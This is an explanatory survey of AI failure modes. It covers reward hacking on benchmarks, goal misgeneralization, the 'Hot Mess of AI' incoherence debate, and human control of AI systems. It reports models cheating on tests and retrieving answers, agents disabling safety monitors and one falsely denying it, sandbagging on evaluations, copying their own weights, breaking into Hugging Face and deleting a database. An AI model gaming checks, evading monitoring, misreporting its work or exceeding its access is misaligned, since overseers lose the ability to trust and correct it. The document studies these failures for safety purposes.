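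Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped when METR tried several prompts on one RE-Bench problem, with 20 runs each. Rogero reproduces the results. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% with a prompt that told it not to reward hack, and 95% with one that asked for methods the task's designer likely intended. With so few runs, these differences may be noise. The gap in cheating between RE-Bench and the other task collection is more informative. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, though the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

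The clearest evidence on how to reduce cheating comes from SWE-bench Pro, a coding test that uses real bugs from public projects. The projects' maintainers have already fixed these bugs, so a model with internet access can look up the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools and a competing model. In 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the projects' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That drop is much smaller than the share of retrieved answers, so the model could apparently have solved many of those bugs without looking up the fix. Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

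*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) followed the same test across several generations of models. It confirmed a violation only if the record showed a specific way around the task that the model knowingly chose to use, and that affected or was intended to affect the grade. By this standard, the share of compared tasks with violations rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

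Luo and colleagues do not credit the recent fall in cheating to better training, because they used records of past runs in which the models did not all have the same access to the internet or to project histories. A later model may have cheated less because it had fewer chances. Their attempted repairs also show how easily a fix can be incomplete. In one task they blocked the command that had revealed the solution, and the old trick no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they removed the copy, new attempts no longer accessed the protected material.

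Even within one company, the rate of cheating depends heavily on what people count. Anthropic screened its training runs for cases in which a model sought answers from outside the task. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, each model tried to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. In response to problems with its computer-use tasks, Anthropic audited them and temporarily removed about half from future training because they rewarded hacking or made it easy.

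The newest comparison, from the security company Gray Swan, found reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Fakti.bg, *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*). So making models more capable does not inevitably lead to reward hacking. But these figures may not carry over to other tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, found that a model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling the results of different tests into a single rate.

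A low rate of detected cheating could also mean that a model has learned to cheat less visibly. METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward the hacks that the monitor misses. It suggested using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model on METR's standard setup. It found the openness of the misconduct somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behavior. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would have to consider whether they had learned to avoid detection.

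### From cheating to taking control

In the takeover scenario, a model learns to pursue its score by any available means, gains access and resources to do so, and then takes control to keep people from interfering.

There is fairly good evidence for the beginning of this sequence. Training rewards some cheating, and models cheat on tasks they have not seen before. Rogero also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, used extra training to change o3's beliefs about what users and the grader preferred. When those preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favored the grader's, and this tendency grew as its original training progressed.

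In 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrative control. In July they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been assigned. Gaining unauthorized access as a means to a score is a limited form of the power-seeking that Bostrom predicted.

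That incident falls far short of permanent control. The models were apparently seeking answers to particular tests, and nothing in Rogero's account suggests a plan beyond them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 bypassed requirements for human approval slightly more than Opus 5 did, but explored the limits of its permissions less often without a reason. The company considers this weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish tasks and does not seek control for its own sake. Experiments in which reward hacking spreads to other misconduct, such as the one in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, make a broader change in goals more plausible. But the later steps, in which a model protects its rewards indefinitely and defeats everyone who tries to stop it, are still extrapolation.

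### Large-scale harm without power-seeking

Bad feedback could also cause great harm through systems that never try to gain power. Suppose electricity companies use AI agents to maintain the software that controls their grids. The agents' developers trained them to pass tests that leave out a rare combination of a heat wave and two failed power lines. The agents write code that passes but can't handle this combination, and they report that everything works. Many companies use the same agents, so when the heat wave comes, their grids fail together.

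Models already pass tests without doing the intended work, and they behave similarly outside tests. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by Transluce, an AI research organization. The study found that models often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and it classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

The blackout itself is an extrapolation. For it to happen, the faults would have to get past human reviewers, appear in many grids at once, and resist quick repair. METR's experience in 2025 is evidence against the first condition, because the code that o3 produced by cheating usually failed in obvious ways. For an existential catastrophe, the damage would also have to be permanent, which is much harder to explain for a blackout than for a takeover. Harm could build up more gradually if a whole society came to pursue goals that are easy to measure.

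METR considers a different kind of harm more plausible. AI companies hope to automate safety research, but progress there is harder to measure than progress in capabilities. It is easy to verify that a program runs faster, but a convincing argument that a model is safe might be wrong. If models cheat wherever checking is weak, they could speed up capabilities research while producing safety research that only looks sound, even if none of them seeks power. A company that relied on this safety research might then release a much more capable system, which could seek power or fail in some other way.

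## Robustness failures: wrong goals, breakdowns and erratic behavior in new conditions

A system can fail even when its designers chose the right objective and scored every training example correctly, because training covers only some of the conditions the system will encounter. Researchers call the difference between the conditions in training and those in later use *distribution shift*. The shift can be as large as the changes brought by a pandemic or as small as a new wording of a familiar request.

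Suppose a pandemic begins and the wards run out of masks at the hospital with the AI purchasing system. The system's competence may have broken down because it has never dealt with such high demand, and it sends small orders to suppliers that have already sold out. The cause may instead be goal misgeneralization, with the system buying plenty of masks but keeping them in the storeroom. Or the system may be erratic, so that given the same records, it would supply the wards on one run and fail to supply them on the next.

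A nurse looking at an empty shelf could not tell whether the system had a wrong goal, had broken down or was behaving erratically. An engineer could start by running the system several times on the same records. If the outcome keeps changing, the system is erratic. If it fails every time, the engineer can check whether it is succeeding at something else. A full storeroom would be good evidence of a wrong goal.

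Of the two technical causes in DeepMind's 2022 review, only goal misgeneralization directly fits the takeover scenario, because a takeover requires a system that competently pursues an unwanted goal for a long time.

### Broken competence and wrong goals

Small changes can make a capable agent fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They had another model reword each task's instructions five ways without changing the meaning. They also made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time and, separately, changed the names and formats of the data. Most models handled the broken tools and altered formats well, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. The newest models were generally a little better. A wrong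 goal probably doesn't explain these failures, since an agent's goal shouldn't depend on how a customer phrases a refund request.

The standard examples of goal misgeneralization come from simple video games. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes three, including CoinRun and a maze game. In CoinRun, agents trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skillfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. In the maze game, agents trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

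The third game had twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still collected all the keys, although they could use only half of them. This result is a little closer to the takeover story, because the agents kept gathering a resource after it had stopped being useful.

An agent may score poorly in a new environment because it has the wrong goal or because it is unable to play. To distinguish these causes, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also reports how well the agents did on levels where the intended and unintended goals require the same behavior, and how well they achieved the unintended goal on levels where the two require different behavior. In the keys game, agents could reach at most three chests on the second kind of level, so an agent carrying more than three keys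 was probably putting too much weight on collecting them. The agents still had the skills to pursue the wrong goal, which distinguishes misgeneralization from a breakdown.

Failures of competence and failures of goals can be harder to separate in agents that choose their own targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent needs some competence to judge whether it can reach a target. If it misjudges, it may pursue a target it should have rejected, and the failure involves both its competence and its goal.

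Something similar happens in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The feedback was right every time, yet the models learned to favor the position instead of the correct answer. Their behavior also changed on kinds of data they had not trained on. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, researchers produced a similar effect without training by reordering the examples in a prompt so that the answer was always A. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern.

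A preference for the first answer is barely a goal, and these models did not plan to protect it. *Emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly, is more worrying. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that researchers have produced it with training data on harmful advice, reward hacking and other subjects. But the developers in those cases rewarded something bad to begin with, so the cases are not clear examples of a good objective generalizing badly.

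Erratic behavior is easy to find in agents that do office work. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports three runs of one expense-reimbursement task in ordinary business software. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, which suggests a consistent fault, though one cannot tell from the score whether the fault lay in its competence or its goal. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the swings to the way each step in a long task depends on the ones before it.

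### How "The Hot Mess of AI" measures inconsistency

If erratic behavior came to account for most AI failures, the takeover scenario would be a poor guide to them. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined what fraction of a model's error comes from consistently doing the wrong thing, what fraction comes from inconsistency, and how the balance changes as models become more capable and tasks become harder. They did the research in a fellowship program at Anthropic in the summer of 2025.

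They start from the claim that the takeover scenario assumes a system has the wrong objective and pursues it coherently for a long time. Neither is true of a language model by default. Developers have to train it to pursue objectives at all and to pursue the right ones, and nobody knows which will be harder.

The measurement relies on a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead gave one trained model the same task repeatedly. They define *error-incoherence* as the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

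For example, a model might answer a yes/no question wrongly with probability *p*. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the model's average answer is 1 − *p*. The correct value is 1, so the bias is *p* and the squared bias is *p*². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The squared bias and the variance add up to *p*, the error rate, and dividing the variance by this total gives an error-incoherence of 1 − *p*.

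| Chance of a wrong answer | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The model in the last row is wrong once in a hundred attempts and has the highest error-incoherence in the table. Error-incoherence can therefore rise simply because a model makes fewer mistakes.

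This arithmetic holds exactly for the paper's coding tasks, where a program either passes or fails each test. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues asked the most advanced models to give a probability for each answer and measured error mainly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. By this measure, a model that always gave the right answer a probability of 70% would have an error made up entirely of bias, even though it favored the right answer every time. The researchers also tried the Brier score, which reduces to 1 − *p* when a model simply picks one of two answers, and found similar trends.

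### Results by reasoning length and model size

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples for each question and used four kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- 500 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified
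- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off or having its objectives changed
- a mathematical exercise in which small models, trained for the purpose, imitated a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface

The clearest result is that, on every kind of task where the researchers measured error-incoherence, it was higher for questions that prompted longer reasoning on average. Coding agents likewise made less consistent errors on tasks that took more actions. Open-ended safety questions had no correct answer from which to measure bias, but the answers to them also varied more as reasoning grew longer. When asked one multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

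Questions that prompt longer reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, separating those that happened to use more reasoning than usual from those that used less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors in the longer attempts were considerably more inconsistent. Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps models go back and correct their mistakes.

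The results for model size are mixed. On the MMLU questions that needed the least reasoning, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the mathematical exercise, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, so a larger share of the remaining error came from inconsistency. The models in this exercise were very small, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), whereas the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison has 32 billion.

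The paper also includes a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. Some participants ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked the same list by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. Only 11 people did the ranking, and they judged by reputation, so the survey is weak evidence about how AI systems fail.

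The yes/no arithmetic could explain some of these results but not others. Larger models improved fastest on the hardest questions, and fewer errors would by themselves raise error-incoherence. It may therefore have risen on those questions only because the models got better.

On the easiest questions, larger models were also more accurate, yet their errors became more consistent. Unlike in the yes/no example, accuracy and error consistency can rise together when a test contains different kinds of questions. Suppose a model always gets one question wrong and has a 20% chance of error on each of nine others. Its error-incoherence is 51%. If a larger model cuts the 20% to 5% but always fails the first question, error-incoherence falls to 29%, because most of the remaining error comes from that question.

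The main result for reasoning length is harder to explain away. Models were less accurate on questions that took more reasoning, which in the yes/no example would lower error-incoherence, but the researchers found that it rose with reasoning length. The mix of questions could again be responsible, if the few errors on easy questions are mostly ones that models make consistently. Some of these might even be mistakes in the answer key, which Hägele and colleagues assume to be perfect. If the key is wrong on a question, a model that always answers it correctly appears to make a consistent error.

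Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question avoids much of this problem. If each question had the same chance of error in both groups, the yes/no formula would give both the same error-incoherence, so the formula alone can't produce the difference.

### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence," which the first version of the paper used without "error" in front of it. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't carry out a plan, but a model with high error-incoherence may carry out nearly all its plans and fail unpredictably on the rest. The LessWrong user RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper switches between these meanings. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would be almost completely incoherent by the paper's definition but would hardly ever fail.

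Sohl-Dickstein replied that this model would still be safer than one with consistent errors, because any goal it wrongly pursued would differ between copies and over time. He apologized for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post, which the authors corrected, but he defended the paper. In the discussion below *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the authors also agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, which is separate from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single attempt are related. *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures*, a follow-up post, uses the term in this narrower sense to describe how unreliable agents are on long tasks.

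RobertM also objected that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smallest models in the mathematical exercise were consistently wrong because they could not follow the correct path, not because they had a misaligned goal. The distinction seems important, though Sohl-Dickstein found it confusing. An agent has high bias if it always fails a task that is too hard for it, and also if it competently pursues the wrong goal. The measure can identify erratic behavior, but it can't separate goal misgeneralization from a consistent breakdown. To do that, researchers need a test like the one in the keys game, where they checked what the agent was succeeding at.

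RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about how model size affects errors. RobertM thinks the paper's emphasis is selective because errors became more consistent with size, or stayed about the same, in most of the experiments. With the Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence on MMLU fell in four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein counts a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence in two of the three main settings, the opinion survey and the mathematical exercise. The result was mixed in the third setting, which used ordinary language models, so RobertM's reading is closer to the evidence about systems that people use.

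They disagree most about deceptive models. RobertM says the paper assumes them away, while Sohl-Dickstein says they fit it easily, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome its designers don't want and would therefore show up as bias. This is true of a schemer that acts on its plan, but the model in Cotra's story behaves well whenever it might be under test. It would make only ordinary mistakes on a science exam, and the researchers would be measuring how consistent those mistakes were. Low bias on these tasks is therefore little evidence against a hidden long-term goal.

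A commenter in the same discussion offers a better argument for the paper's relevance. If a system's abilities carried over to new situations but its intended goal did not, it would competently pursue a different goal, so its failures should be consistent rather than random. Finding mostly inconsistent failures would be evidence against this scenario, although the commenter calls the present evidence "extremely weak."

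Another commenter finds the result for reasoning length trivial. They argue that everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but there is no reason to expect more misaligned goals, so the share of error due to variance must grow. This does not follow, because more frequent mistakes on a question add bias as well as variance, as the yes/no example shows.

Difficulty could distort the result in a less obvious way. On some questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a longer one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers even if the model were just as accurate and careful. The comparison within each question does not rule this out. A stronger test would vary the length of the reasoning while keeping the available arguments fixed.

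Error-incoherence may also combine several faults that need different repairs, so knowing only that an agent's errors vary would not tell developers which repair to try. The agent might lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for a danger that one more search would have revealed, or have all the relevant information but weigh it badly and choose differently each time. Developers could test for the first fault by repeating the instruction just before the decision, and for the second by prompting the agent to check before it acts.

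### Consistency on longer tasks

Later studies confirm that agents are often inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness turned off where possible. They scored each task as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of the five runs, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Average scores were low for every model. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases.

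Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which fits the idea that capability does not automatically bring consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a problem. As tasks got harder, some models became steadily more consistent and others steadily less.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also considers whether agents vary from run to run because they choose different plans. Removing ambiguity from the instructions helped, but agents could still behave differently each time. The researchers then gave agents information from earlier runs to see whether this would make their choice of plan more consistent.

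Agents are still far more consistent than a series of coin flips. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older test in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at customer-service tasks, but succeeded on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only about 2% of the time, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and poor at others.

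The same is true of METR's longer tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning that the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. When the agent failed, trying again would therefore often not have helped, though it may have made different mistakes each time, since there are many ways to fail a long programming task.

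METR summarizes an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Another analysis that Zhao cites requires four runs in a row to succeed, which makes the horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This helps show how failures arise, because the horizon would be four times shorter if an agent faced the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. Four runs would then carry as much total risk as one run of a task four times as long.

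The smaller ratio could mean that the risk rises as a task goes on, perhaps because early errors cause later ones. Some researchers had concluded that the risk falls, because success rates drop more slowly with task length than they would if every minute of every task carried the same risk. Zhao shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. If the risk per minute is constant within each task but much higher on some tasks than on others, the agent's successes on long tasks will come almost entirely from the low-risk ones. Its overall success rate will then drop slowly even though the risk doesn't fall during any task.

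Zhao's own estimates point toward a rising risk for the five most capable models in METR's first data release. In the second release, that evidence disappears when Zhao excludes tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured. Long tasks might also be harder for AI than their human times suggest. To find out, researchers would have to test agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths.

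### Accidents without a goal, and plans despite inconsistency

Hägele and colleagues think their results make future AI failures more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals the AI wasn't trained to have. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Smaller accidents have already happened. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to.

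One study found that recent models broke rules less often than older ones and that severe violations were rare. But rare failures add up over many tasks. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a destructive error on each task would have a 63% chance of at least one such error in 10,000 tasks. Even a nuclear plant meltdown would fall far short of an existential catastrophe unless it started a chain of failures that people could not stop. A malfunction with no goal behind it could also contribute to a loss of control.

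Hägele and colleagues say much less about goals that developers train into a model by mistake. They believe the rewards in their tasks had no serious flaws, and their scoring would have counted a coding agent that cheated its way past the tests as making no error. They expect mistakes in the training objective to dominate if capable models eventually eliminate other kinds of error, so they recommend more research on reward hacking.

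Inconsistency might protect people from a takeover, since a system that kept making unpredictable mistakes would have difficulty carrying out a long secret plan. But the paper also gives a reason not to rely on this. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. They consider averaging impractical for actions that can't be undone, but a system could compare many drafts of a plan before acting on any of them. Companies also have a strong reason to make their agents dependable over long tasks. If they succeed by having copies check each other's work, they will remove the random errors but leave any wrong goal that the copies share.

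## Control failures: when people cannot notice, correct or stop a system

A system that has a wrong goal or behaves erratically usually does lasting harm only if people fail to catch it in time. When the hospital's purchasing system hoarded masks, a nurse and a manager corrected the problem within an afternoon. Their response followed what engineers call a control loop. People observe what a system is doing, judge whether it is acceptable, and intervene if it isn't. The intervention then has to take effect, and people check whether it has.

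The idea comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 described control as using communication and feedback to regulate a system toward a goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides this feedback loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. With AI, it helps to treat the effect of the intervention as a fourth part, because a command to stop may arrive too late or change nothing.

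### How each link can fail

People may miss a problem because their measurements are late, coarse or biased. If the hospital's managers saw only monthly totals, a storeroom full of masks would look like good planning. A misaligned system could make this worse by behaving well whenever people were watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

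Judgment can fail even when people have all the facts. The same report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably. In another study, clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after they began using AI. These failures can occur without the AI misleading anyone on purpose, though a deceptive system would benefit from the same weaknesses.

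AI developers also use other AI systems to do some of the judging. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that this includes safety evaluations, so staff may struggle to understand the oversight.

People sometimes recognize a problem and still don't intervene. OpenAI received an alert from a security tool on June 27, 2026, weeks before its models attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. This was a human failure, separate from any fault in the models. In other cases, a misaligned system might persuade its operators to leave it running, or a society might depend too heavily on a harmless but faulty system to agree to switch it off.

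Finally, people may intervene too late or without effect. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers groups of AI systems that compete for energy or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can step in, even if none of them resists its operators. A misaligned system could resist by running copies of itself elsewhere. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that safeguards must operate as fast as the agents do.

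Every link can break for ordinary reasons, so some researchers treat loss of control as a safety engineering problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing coding work for the company had weakened the internal systems that flag misbehavior. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic alerts to the security team. A staff member had told it not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat app, and it decided that this instruction covered safety alerts too, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. In the other case, which came to light on October 6, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor to make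 a program match the code it was copying. It then told the user it had not done so.

OpenAI did not rank either case among its most severe, and Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that the company listed no outside parties as affected. But OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

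OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation." The agents may have been too eager to carry out their instructions, which OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Or they may have a tendency to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify it. OpenAI found that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. This fits either explanation, since an overeager agent could misjudge its instructions and an evasive one could use them as an excuse.

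The false denial looks more sinister, but coding agents often misreport their work for less worrying reasons. Comparing how often agents remove monitors with how often they remove other features that get in their way would be more informative. If they remove monitors no more often, overeagerness is probably enough to explain the behavior. If they remove monitors more often, especially on tasks they could finish without touching them, a tendency to avoid oversight becomes more likely. OpenAI is developing tests for such a tendency.

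The disclosures can't show how common the behavior is. OpenAI did not say how many similar tasks its agents completed with monitoring intact, and it largely decides which incidents to publish. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation required the company to disclose such events, though the EU's AI Act might. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

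Human control has also worked at OpenAI, where people noticed a problem, judged it serious and intervened before release. In September the company canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model reportedly showed more deception in internal tests than earlier models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

In the October cases, the security team lost its alerts whatever the agents' motives were, but the motives matter a great deal when choosing a fix. Clearer instructions would help an agent that had misunderstood, while an agent looking for an excuse could find another excuse. OpenAI is making it harder for models to disable monitoring, which would help in both cases.

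### Three definitions of loss of control

Whether the October cases count as loss of control depends on which definition is used. The safety report, the Singapore Consensus and the EU's Code of Practice each have their own. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduces the code, a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the AI Act.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | EU Code of Practice |
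|---|---|---|---|
| What people lose | All control, so that AI operates outside anyone's control | Human control over advanced AI | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Chance of recovery | Extremely costly or impossible | No clear path | Not specified |
| Number of systems | One or more | One to many | "A model" |
| How it happens | Mainly AI undermining control | AI undermining control, or people ceding it | Not specified |

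The definitions differ most on reversibility. The first edition of the safety report, published in 2025, also required that there be "no clear path to regaining control." Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, pointed out that this left unclear whether a slow and expensive recovery would count. The 2026 edition settles the question by including losses that are extremely costly to reverse. Gruetzemacher argues that people need response plans for these losses but must prevent irreversible ones in advance, so the distinction also helps with planning.

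The EU definition doesn't require the loss of control to be hard to reverse, so a literal reading would cover incidents that already happen. Stix and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They argue for a narrower reading because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must be able to affect the EU market significantly and spread widely. The Code's text supports this reading, since signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to resolve doubts about its list of risks by considering the probability and severity of harm and the legal definition of systemic risk.

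The October cases were not a loss of control by the safety report's definition, because nothing suggests that OpenAI had trouble correcting the agents. They come closer to the definition in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which was written for AI systems that work inside the companies developing them. That paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to internal code. Turning off a monitor makes auditing less reliable, even if people can still reverse the change once they find it.

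Checking whether people control each system can miss a loss of control over the systems' combined effect. Suppose a thousand hospitals use purchasing systems that compete for masks. Each hospital can direct, modify and shut down its own system, so nobody has lost control of a model in the EU's sense. Yet no hospital can end the resulting shortage alone, and the first to stop competing may get fewer masks.

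The Singapore Consensus covers the widest range of causes, including AI that undermines control in pursuit of its own goals, people who deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and a gradual transfer of economic, cultural and political influence to AI. The safety report concentrates on what it calls active loss of control. Under human autonomy, it discusses some of the passive kind, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that most existing frameworks focus on misalignment, including deception and scheming. A company that followed those frameworks could prepare thoroughly for the takeover scenario and overlook its own growing dependence on AI.

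### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to clarify the term "loss of control" by examining what people who write about it think would happen. They searched 130 works for passages that explained in detail how AI could cause a particular outcome. Forty of the scenarios they found fit at least one of four definitions in policy documents and expert reports, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage.

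They placed these 12 on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from causing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. They derived three degrees from the graph.

| Degree | Meaning | Number of the 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain | 0 |
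| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, permanent harm, such as human extinction | 4 |

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion in damage. This is the highest economic threshold for a national-level event in a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. The scenarios ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion. Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" should not include deviations, so the term would not cover OpenAI's October cases.

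The eight bounded scenarios included two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war. In one scenario, an AI locks administrators out of essential systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery takes a long time. So even a loss of control in which AI resists people need not end in takeover. However, the count of eight out of 12 reflects what people have written, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

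Stix and colleagues also used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so each scenario has the same score on both axes of the graph. The graph therefore cannot show a brief disaster with an enormous death toll, or a comfortable situation that nobody can reverse. They made half of the estimates themselves with rough calculations, and acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

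They also left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, and a permanent loss of influence is hard to place in a scheme that measures harm in dollars. None of the 12 scenarios is a small accident, but this is only weak evidence about what the term means, since people writing about the dangers of future AI have little reason to describe a mistaken purchase in detail.

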